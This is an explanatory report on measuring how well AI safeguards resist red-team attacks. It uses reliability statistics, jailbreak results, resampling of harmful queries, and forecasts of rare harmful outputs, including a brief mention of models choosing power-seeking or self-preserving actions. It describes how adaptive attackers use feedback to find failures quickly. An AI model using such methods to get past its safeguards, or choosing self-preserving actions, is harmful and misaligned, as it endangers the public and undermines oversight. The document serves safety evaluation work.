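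But C0 sets an absolute threshold, so the number of attempts doesn't cancel out. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 additional successes a year. With 20 attempts a year, the assistant adds 0.12 successes, and the safeguards that quadruple the time needed pass. With 40 attempts, it adds 0.24, and the same safeguards fail. Better red teaming would not show which number of attempts is right.

A developer can choose conservative values to be safe, but the safety margins multiply. If it doubles each of five factors that are multiplied together, the estimated risk is 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

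A model can also be worse than no model if people treat its best guess as certain. Brown and Cox give an example in which an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with 60%. The defender can protect heavily against one plan or lightly against both. Under a conventional analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should spend everything on protecting against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 576,000 for protecting lightly against both.

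Brown and Cox recommend choosing the action whose worst case is best across all the probabilities that fit what the defender knows, which is a sensible way to use the uplift model. If the evidence in the worked example is consistent with anywhere from 5 to 80 attempts a year, safeguards that quadruple the time needed leave the assistant adding between 0.03 and 0.49 successes. To stay below the threshold of 0.2 even with 80 attempts, the safeguards would have to multiply the time needed by just over six.

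## What follows when a red team succeeds once, or never?

Red teams usually give a safety case very little data on attack times. AISI published a single attack time for each of the two models it compared, and Anthropic's first programme ended without a universal jailbreak. Either kind of result puts only wide limits on the mean time to compromise. Calculating these limits here involves assuming a constant hazard rate λ, so that the mean time is μ = 1/λ. The Chalmers students' attacks roughly fitted this assumption, but Holm's much larger set of intrusions did not, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than calculated.

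### One break

Suppose a team breaks a system after T hours. Whatever the mean is, the ratio T/μ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. It falls below 0.02532 in 2.5% of tests, because 1 − exp(−0.02532) = 0.025, and it exceeds 3.689 in another 2.5%, because exp(−3.689) = 0.025. In the other 95% of tests,

0.02532 ≤ T/μ ≤ 3.689

which rearranges to

T/3.689 ≤ μ ≤ T/0.02532

If a red team succeeds once, after seven hours, the 95% interval for the mean time to compromise runs from 1.9 to 276 hours. Nearly every equally skilled attacker would succeed within an eight-hour day if the mean were 1.9 hours, but only about 3% would if it were 276 hours.

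AISI's two times, ten minutes and seven hours, differ by a factor of 42. If both models had the same mean time, the second attack would have a 1/(1 + x) chance of taking more than x times as long as the first, which is 2.5% when x is 39. The 95% interval for the ratio of the means therefore runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or from about 1.1 to 1,600. The later model was probably harder to break, but these two times barely rule out equal strength. The interval also does not account for the public attack that AISI used on the earlier model.

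More breaks would narrow the limits quickly. If a system is broken r times in a total of S hours, 2S/μ follows a chi-square distribution (a standard distribution found in statistical tables) with 2r degrees of freedom. The intervals are then as follows:

| Breaks of each system | 95% interval for the mean, if the breaks average 7 hours | 95% interval for the ratio, if the averages differ by a factor of 42 |
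|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 276 hours | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 3 | 2.9 to 34 hours | 7 to 240 |
| 5 | 3.4 to 22 hours | 11 to 160 |
| 10 | 4.1 to 15 hours | 17 to 100 |

Five breaks of each model would be good evidence that the later model was at least ten times as strong, provided that each break came from a separate team starting from scratch.

### No break

With a constant hazard rate, the chance of T hours without a break is exp(−λT). A high rate makes such a quiet test unlikely, so the tester can look for the rate at which its chance drops to 5%:

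exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

If a red team finds nothing in T hours, then by the "rule of three" the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of compromise is no higher than about 3/T per hour. A test of 3,000 hours without a compromise therefore supports only the claim that the mean time to compromise is at least about 1,000 hours.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% describes the test. If the true rate were above the limit, the test would have had at most a 5% chance of ending without a compromise. This does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being this strong. To calculate that probability, an analyst also needs a prior, which states how likely each rate seemed before the test.

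The rule also gives the amount of testing a safety case would need. Suppose real attackers are as skilled as the testers and will spend a total of A hours. λA must be no more than 0.105 to keep the chance of at least one success at or below 10%. To establish this with 95% confidence, the red team must work for about 28 times A hours without a success. In the worked example of misuse risk, 20 people a year spent an average of ten 40-hour weeks each, or 8,000 hours in total. The red team would then need about 227,000 hours without a success, which is more than a century of full-time work for one person. If the attackers were novices who needed ten times as long as the testers, about 23,000 hours would be enough.

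### How long will the quiet last?

A developer may also want the chance that its system will survive another s hours of attack after t quiet hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate it for an observer who starts with a flat prior, which gives every value of λ the same weight. The chance of t quiet hours at rate λ is exp(−λt). After the test, the observer's beliefs about λ are proportional to this, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives the density t exp(−λt). The chance of s more quiet hours is the average of exp(−λs) over these beliefs:

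∫ exp(−λs) × t exp(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. When s equals t, the answer is one half, so the observer should expect an even chance that the quiet will last as long again. After the 3,000 quiet hours of Anthropic's first programme, the chance of surviving another 3,700, the total from its public demonstration, is 3,000/6,700, or 45%.

After t hours of attack without a success, the chance that the system survives another s hours stays above 95% only while s is less than t/19. After 3,000 such hours, this observer can be 95% confident that the system will survive the next 158 hours of attack, or about four weeks of one person's work.

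Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is "rather unrealistic", since most observers know something about a system before they test it. They also tried priors that favoured reliable systems. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of running for another million. In one of their examples, the observer had to believe before the test that the chance was 46%. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

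### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs such as aircraft controls, which may be allowed a failure probability of only one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the average time between failures is ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years.

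Observing one failure would still leave large uncertainty. Butler and Finelli describe a test in which the testers stop at the first failure and reject the system if that failure comes too early. If the testers set the time limit so that they wrongly reject a good system only 5% of the time, they will accept a system ten times worse more than half the time.

AI safeguards may not need to withstand billions of hours of attack, but their developers face the same difficulty even with a lower target, because an hour of an expert red teamer's time costs much more than an hour of computer time.

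A developer's good record can only partly make up for a short test. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n previous uses. If the observer starts with no view of the method's success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, the next product still has a 10% chance of falling short. This calculation assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, but they found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

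Another approach is to use several protections, test each one separately and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the protections fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Suppose three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails when any two of them fail together. If the failures were independent, we would expect about three system failures in 100 million hours. If the true rate were one in 100,000 hours, over 300 times higher, there would still be a 92% chance of seeing no system failure in a year of testing. A developer who tested a model's trained refusals and its classifiers separately could likewise underestimate how often both fail, because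 an unusual request might get past both.

Computing has become cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that testers could now simulate far more operation than in 1993. They added that other things then limit the evidence, such as whether the testers can trust the program that decides which runs have failed. Automated red teaming has the same weakness. If a grader recognizes only half of the successful attacks, 3,000 hours with no recorded success support a mean time to compromise of 500 hours instead of 1,000, and running more attacks does not improve the grader.

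Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed limit on what tests can establish, although other writers had attributed one to them. How much a developer can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget.

### Combining a quiet test with partial confidence

Because a test in which the red team never succeeds adds so little by itself, the result depends heavily on how an analyst describes the confidence that existed before it. Few experts can give a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, so analysts often pick a mathematically convenient one. Zhao and colleagues consider this dangerous when there are few or no failures, because the added assumptions then strongly affect the answer.

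Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only part of a prior from the expert. The analyst considers every complete prior that fits the expert's partial statement, updates each one with the test result, and reports the worst conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls the priors that fit the statement "feasible".

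Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, after the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Experts there could not agree that the protection software would fail in fewer than one in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Some people in the discussions seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could safely treat the weaker one as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when that reasoning is justified.

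In one of their examples, an expert is 99% sure that the chance of failure per demand is below 0.0005 and states no other belief. The most pessimistic prior consistent with that puts 99% of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and 1% at certain failure. The expected chance of failure is then 0.0105, which is 21 times the expert's bound.

A short test of 50 demands without a failure greatly reduces the expected chance of failure, to 0.000573. The test shows that the system doesn't fail every time, so the worst remaining possibility for the doubtful 1% is a failure rate of about one in 50, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the test to have missed. The expected chance of failure can never fall below 0.0005, however long the test continues, because the expert has said nothing about lower values. This floor disappears if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults,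 but that would be hard to defend for an AI safeguard, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about one fatality per 92 million miles. To be 95% confident that a car is at least this safe, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a fatality. If the analyst is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, conservative Bayesian inference requires only 69 million. If the analyst is only 10% sure of this beforehand, it requires 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends the method for reducing testing to a feasible amount when confidence is already fairly high.

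The same calculation works in attack hours. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its safeguards have a mean time to compromise of at least 100,000 hours, and wants to be 95% sure that the mean is at least 1,000. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 100,000 hours and 10% just below 1,000. After T quiet hours, the developer's confidence is

0.9 exp(−T/100,000) / [0.9 exp(−T/100,000) + 0.1 exp(−T/1,000)]

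This reaches 95% after 755 hours, about a quarter of what the rule of three requires. A developer that was only 10% sure at the start would need about 5,200 hours.

The saving depends on whether the developer can justify starting with 90% confidence in a mean of 100,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with history, such as the fraction of similar systems with similar checks that turned out to be safe. AISI's experts broke most of the systems that have published times, and did so within hours, so this history gives little support for that confidence.

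An analyst must also search again for the worst prior whenever the question changes. Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst prior for the next demand may not be the worst one for surviving a thousand demands. Zhao and colleagues found that reusing a worst case in this way gives overly optimistic results.

### Would an unsafe system have failed the test?

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a test result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 0.1 makes the odds ten times lower and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one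 result could change the odds within a fixed testing budget.

Her main example is a set of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%. If the model answers none of the 520 harmfully, the ratio is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

An observer who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would give a ratio of about 0.07 and reduce the chance to 7%. Clean results are therefore good evidence about common failures but not about rare ones.

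A single harmful answer can be evidence that a model is acceptable. At the higher rates, an unsafe model would give about five harmful answers on average, so seeing only one is more likely with the acceptable model. At the lower rates, one harmful answer multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 1.5.

These calculations treat the prompts as independent, which they are not if many are rewordings of one another. An expert who adapts each prompt to the last answer departs even further from independence. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it breaks a safe one. A failed campaign has the ratio

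(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11, which is stronger evidence than the 520 clean prompts at the lower rates. But a high success rate alone does not make a red team's failure good evidence. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the ratio is 1. The team breaks nine systems in ten whether they are safe or not, so the developer learns nothing from a failed campaign about whether this system is safe.

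AISI's red team breaks every system, so success alone does not distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, though the time it took to succeed might.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and builds on the 1983 work behind the rule of three. The harm rates are assumed and the values of q₁ and q₀ are illustrative, but the basic argument doesn't depend on them. She considers q₀ especially hard to measure because a tester would need a system already known to be safe.

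### The same comparison in hours

Suppose an unsafe system has a mean time to compromise of 500 hours and a safe one 5,000. The chance of 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a compromise is exp(−6), or 0.25%, for the unsafe system and exp(−0.6), or 55%, for the safe one, a ratio of about 0.005. After seeing that result, an observer who began with even odds would put the chance that the system is unsafe below half a percent.

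A break can also be evidence of safety if it comes late enough. The likelihood ratio for a first break at t hours is 10 exp(−0.0018t), because the unsafe system has ten times the hazard but is less likely to have lasted until then. A break at seven hours multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by almost ten, and a break at about 1,280 hours leaves them unchanged. A first break at 3,000 hours divides the odds by about 22. That is stronger evidence of safety than a test that stops after 1,000 hours without a break, which divides them by only six.

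Kaur shows that how low the ratio must be depends on the odds before the test that the system is unsafe, and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay release unnecessarily. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad and the odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. With mean times to compromise of 500 and 5,000 hours, reaching that ratio would take about 2,560 hours without a compromise. If the developer began with odds of nine to one that the system was unsafe, it would take about 3,780 hours, so 3,000 would no longer be enough.

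All this assumes that the team could have found the break. If an unsafe system is weak only against a method the team does not know, the team would probably find nothing in the unsafe system or a safe one. The ratio is then 1, whether the test lasts 3,000 hours or 30,000.

In practice, a developer will be unsure whether its team has the relevant method. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the team lacks it and could not break either system:

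| Quiet hours | Ratio if the team certainly has the method | Ratio with a 10% chance that it lacks the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000002 | 0.45 |
| 30,000 | practically zero | 0.98 |

A 10% doubt about the team makes the 3,000 hours without a success much weaker evidence. The ratio never falls below 0.16 however long this team tests without success, so it cannot meet the threshold of 0.01.

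After about 2,300 hours, further time without a compromise weakens the evidence. A capable team would eventually break even the safe system, so a very long period without a compromise suggests that the team is not capable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds a similar effect for software whose test runs may depend on one another. When the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence must eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate.

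More hours from the same team cannot resolve this doubt, but a positive control can. A positive control, which Kaur recommends, is a reference system known to have the problem the team is looking for. If the team breaks it, the developer learns that the team has at least one relevant method and gets an estimate of how long the team takes to break an unsafe system.

That estimate is as uncertain as any other attack time. If one team breaks the reference system after 500 hours, the 95% interval for its mean is 136 to about 19,700 hours, which includes the 5,000 assumed for the safe system. Five independent breaks averaging 500 hours would narrow the interval to 244 to 1,540 hours. If the reference system's mean were 1,540 hours rather than 500, the ratio for 3,000 hours without a break would be 0.26 instead of 0.005.

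## Why can attackers quickly find failures that ordinary use almost never meets?

Ordinary users run into failures by accident, whereas attackers search for them and can learn from every attempt. A system's failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a separate measure from the time an attacker needs to make it fail. A system can fail very rarely in ordinary use yet very quickly under attack, or it can take attackers a long time to break and still fail often by accident.

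### Chance and search

Suppose a system accepts a billion different inputs and exactly one makes it fail. Someone who picks inputs at random needs a billion attempts on average to find it. But suppose each attempt also reveals which half of the remaining inputs contains the bad one. About 30 attempts are enough, because halving a billion 30 times leaves roughly one. At one attempt a minute, this search takes half an hour, compared with an average of about 1,900 years for random trials.

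If every harmless input produces the same response, the attacker learns almost nothing from each attempt and has to guess at random. Avoiding repeats only halves the average number of attempts needed, from 1 billion to 500 million.

The attacker can succeed even with unreliable feedback. If each hint is wrong a tenth of the time and the errors are independent, the attacker can test each half nine times and use the majority result. This takes 270 attempts and finds the bad input about 97% of the time.

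A developer can change how often accidents happen while barely changing how many attempts an attacker needs, or the reverse. Making the bad input one in a trillion instead of one in a billion makes accidents a thousand times rarer, but the attacker needs only ten more attempts. If the developer instead removes the feedback that guides the attacker's search, accidents are as frequent as before, but the attacker needs hundreds of millions of attempts.

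Most real feedback is less helpful than perfect halving. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used graded feedback to estimate how often randomly generated prompts make a language model produce an extremely long or repetitive answer. For length, they ran 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, the shortest of which set a cutoff. They then tried 900 variations on those prompts, kept only the ones whose answers stayed above that cutoff, and repeated the process until they reached the target length. Because each round covers a tenth of the cases in the previous round, they could still calculate how rare the final answers were.

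Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 evaluations to estimate that about one prompt in 3,000 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). The same number of random samples would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate. On the same schedule, a one-in-a-billion failure would take about 8,200 evaluations instead of a billion, if the score remained a good guide for failures that rare. They claim accuracy only for the much more common events that they could check by direct sampling.

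Answer length is unusually good feedback because it can increase a little at a time, whereas a refusal may give no sign of how close a request came to succeeding. Kaur says the most important open question for her results is whether adaptive testing can do better than random testing when harm is rare.

### Accidents and attacks need separate evidence

Suppose a model has answered a billion ordinary prompts without a failure. By the rule of three, its developer can be 95% confident that fewer than three in a billion such prompts cause one. This is excellent evidence that ordinary users will rarely cause a failure by accident, but an attacker who searches for one could still find it within half an hour.

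A long red-team time can be equally misleading about accidents. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million causes a failure that nobody could have guessed, and a tester types 60 prompts an hour. The tester would need nearly 17,000 hours on average to find it, but a service that receives a billion prompts a day would have a thousand failures daily. The tester might also overlook the failure, because a red team that looks for forbidden answers has no reason to check whether the model gives the wrong drug dose in reply to a harmless question.

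Deliberately difficult prompts are also an unreliable guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared failure rates estimated from such prompts with rates estimated by running a new model on a sample of real traffic. The real traffic gave better estimates for 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content, but it was not clearly better overall than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue.

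A model's failure rate depends on the inputs it is given. When Eshra and colleagues changed how they generated their random prompts, one model's rate of overlong answers fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for another, unless something links the two. All the failures could be among inputs that the test hardly ever draws. She also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the harmful prompts over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That is unsurprising for prompts that imitate attacks, and she notes that it does not show how closely they resemble real attacks.

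A safety case should therefore estimate the harm from accidents separately and add it to the expected harm from attacks:

expected harm from accidents = ordinary prompts × failure rate × harm per accident

Failure-free operation helps to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, while red-team times help to estimate an attacker's chance of success. Confusing the two estimates matters most when the harms differ greatly, for instance when someone who gets a dangerous answer by accident has no use for it, but an attacker needs it to carry out a plan.

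### One flaw among a million

Attackers can have an advantage even without feedback if a system has enough flaws. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) describes an extreme case with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours is still very unlikely to have found that bug first.

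Let N be the number of flaws and τ the average time to find any particular one. An attacker who can use any flaw needs τ/N hours on average. A defender who works for H hours finds a particular flaw with probability

1 − exp(−H/τ)

With Anderson's numbers, the defender finds about 1,000 bugs in a million hours but has a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker finds. Even if the defender fixed all 1,000, the attacker's expected time to find a bug would rise by only one hour. The defender would need 2.3 billion hours, 2.3 million times as long as the attacker, for a 90% chance of already knowing the attacker's bug.

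Anderson had made the argument a year earlier in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), which compared an attacker who works 1,000 hours a year with an army defender who has the benefit of ten million. He wrote that after a year the defender would have found 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that the attacker's bug was among them. His assumptions give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so the error understates his case.

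The conclusion depends on there being many flaws. A system with a single flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find would look the same to an attacker, but a defender with a million hours would almost certainly find it first. A red-team time of 1,000 hours therefore doesn't show whether the defender can repair the system.

The flaws must also be about equally hard to find. Suppose ten easy flaws account for half the total failure rate. The defender would almost certainly find all ten in its million hours, so half of the attackers' first discoveries would be flaws the defender already knew.

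Finally, the two sides must search independently. If they use the same tools and try the same things, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the side with more hours. Anderson acknowledges that testers don't search at random but concentrate on recently added code and whatever interests them, and that a second tester may quickly find new bugs in software that the first tested until it seemed reliable. This supports his claim that different people find different flaws, but it also means a defender can respond by employing many different testers.

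In the 2001 paper, Anderson considers three ways out for the defender:

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. The attacker then needs 100 times as many hours, which is still far fewer than the defender.
- A single repair may remove a whole class of bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents one common programming error.
- The part of the system that security depends on may be small enough to check thoroughly. Anderson doubted that software companies would accept this soon, because it would make applications harder to write.

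His wider model makes similar assumptions about how testers find bugs. A later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, says in its abstract that most real systems will deviate from these assumptions in important ways.

AISI's record of universal jailbreaks shows that AI safeguards have flaws, but not how many each system has. Comparing the jailbreaks that independent red teams find would help estimate that number. If two teams each find ten jailbreaks and five are the same, a simple estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. If they have none in common, the total is probably much larger. The estimate is likely to be too low when some jailbreaks are easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones.

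### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can test a model on only thousands of prompts, but they want to know how it will behave over billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast the worst failures from a small sample that may contain none. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. If the model answers a query once in 1,000 tries and refuses the rest, that query has an "elicitation probability" of 0.1%. This probability measures the risk from a query even when a single test would probably end in a refusal.

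The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a query with elicitation probability p, the score is

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assume a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, then extends the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds.

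For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. This tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². On the straight line, each further tenfold increase halves it again, so the forecast is 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^(−0.5), or 32%, for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had seen nothing above 1% would expect some users to find a query that works about a third of the time.

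Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute to calculate than the probability of any useful answer.

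| Measure | Extreme-value method | Simpler method (log-normal) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

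A smaller test sampled each query at least 100 times and measured whether the answers contained useful information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action when given ordinary instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently in open-ended work.

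The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require generating millions to billions of test queries.

### Asking again, and inputs nobody sampled

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that repeating a harmful query can be enough to get a harmful answer, even without a jailbreak. They tested five models on 313 harmful queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when each was asked once. After 10,000 samples per query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. The share for the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

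An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or safe, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could inflate the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the queries as broken even if every answer were safe. Olmo's lower figure suggests the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities from few samples by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of a harmful answer of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing one. They also extend the forecasts to queries outside the sample. However, they found that innocent rewording can change a query's probability of producing a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an estimate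 for one wording is a poor guide to another.

Forecasts fail more seriously when the sample lacks a whole kind of input. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050.

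Schwarzer and Niekum separate three sources of error in the forecast. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes it slightly too high. Curvature, where the true scores bend away from the straight line, can make it too high or too low. If the sample misses a rare and dangerous kind of input, the forecast is too low. In one of their experiments, prompts that a computer had optimized to extract a password made up 0.32% of the total. A sample of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line through its scores described only the ordinary attempts. The larger set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

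Their remedy trains the model so that its highest scores fall closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and have not tested the method on the largest ones.

### Why the forecasts don't cover an attacker who adapts

Jones and colleagues assume that the sampled queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they limit their misuse tests to "non-adaptive adversaries". Someone who sends the same request thousands of times, or runs a script that varies it without using the model's answers, roughly fits this description. Each attempt is an independent draw, so the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the elicitation probability of a single attempt.

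An attacker who adapts each query to the last answer draws from a different distribution every time. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that one query in a billion will break its model. An attacker who tried 30 queries at random would have a three in a hundred million chance of success. But if each answer lets the attacker rule out half the remaining candidates, 30 queries can narrow a billion candidates to about one, so the attacker will probably succeed.

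Searching for failures can mislead us about ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong area or gets stuck.

A developer could try to forecast over attackers instead of queries by treating each complete attack campaign as one draw and extrapolating from the most successful campaigns. But the smallest samples Jones and colleagues used contained 100 queries, and 100 independent expert campaigns would cost far more than 100 queries. The campaigns would also represent only the kinds of attackers the developer had recruited.

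### When a red-team time does apply to rare failures

A red team's time to compromise is good evidence of how soon attackers will find a rare failure if the testers search at least as well as the attackers, get at least as much feedback, and can try the same inputs.

An effective attacker uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. If a team spends a week running a fixed list of 10,000 prompts and finds no failures, the developer can report that result but should not describe it as a week of resistance to attack, because an attacker who adapts might find a failure in an afternoon.

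Testers and attackers with the same skill can get different amounts of feedback. AISI's inside access to OpenAI's safeguards gave its testers more feedback than outsiders get. But attackers get more than testers do if they have their own copy of an open-weight model and the testers use an ordinary chat window. The attackers can see how likely the model was to give each possible answer, which may show that a refused request came close to succeeding. They can also make as many attempts as their computers allow, with no risk of a ban.

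The testers must use the same kinds of input that the deployed model accepts, because a failure that occurs for one in a billion typed questions may occur for one in ten images or very long documents. If the model accepts all of these and the testers only typed questions, their time to compromise applies only to attackers who also only type questions.

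## How well do red teamers stand in for real attackers?

Red teamers are usually more skilled than most real attackers, but there are far fewer of them and they have to obey the law. Their time to compromise can therefore be longer or shorter than a real attacker's. If it is longer, the system looks more secure than it is, which is a worse error than underestimating its security.

Whether red-team time overstates or understates the time real attackers would need depends on who the attackers are. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), a developer who wants to claim that its red team is "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users must first work out who those users might be, what resources they have and how strongly they want to cause a catastrophe. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, would also ask how many malicious users there are,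 whether they know which model they are attacking, and whether they can keep querying it.

| | Red teamers | Real attackers | The measured time is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mostly experts | Mostly novices, with some experts | Too short for novices, too long for anyone better than the team |
| Number | A few people, or a few hundred in a contest | Possibly thousands | Too long for the first break |
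| Time | Days or weeks | Possibly months | Too short if the test stopped before a break |
| Money | Wages and a small budget | From almost nothing to a government's funds | Too short for poor attackers, too long for rich ones |
| Information | Often a briefing on the safeguards and quick feedback | Public information, including methods that appear after the test | Too short at first, too long once better methods spread |
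| Access | Often free use with no bans | Limited by bans, unless they can download the model | Too short for an online service, too long for a downloadable model |
| Legal limits | Must obey the law | May use stolen accounts or identities | Too long |
| Motive | Pay, reputation or curiosity | Profit, ideology or revenge | Too long if the testers are bored or want the model released |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration that two of these differences made easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and then repair any weakness it found.

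The demonstration was also harder than misuse in one respect, because its main prize required a universal jailbreak. Four participants obtained detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, but Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks to be clearly universal. A real attacker who has the answers doesn't need the method to work on other questions. If all four count as breaches, the mean time to breach falls from 3,700 hours to 925. Three is perhaps a fairer count, because one participant had to supply parts of an answer.

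Legal limits on red teamers can also badly distort the measured time to compromise. In the earlier example of a cost curve, two bans added 30 hours to a tester's 20. A criminal who could replace each banned account with a stolen one in an hour would need 22 hours instead of 50. The adjustment Clymer and colleagues make for illegal methods matters a great deal, but it rests on experts' judgement, not on a test.

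### The effect of numbers

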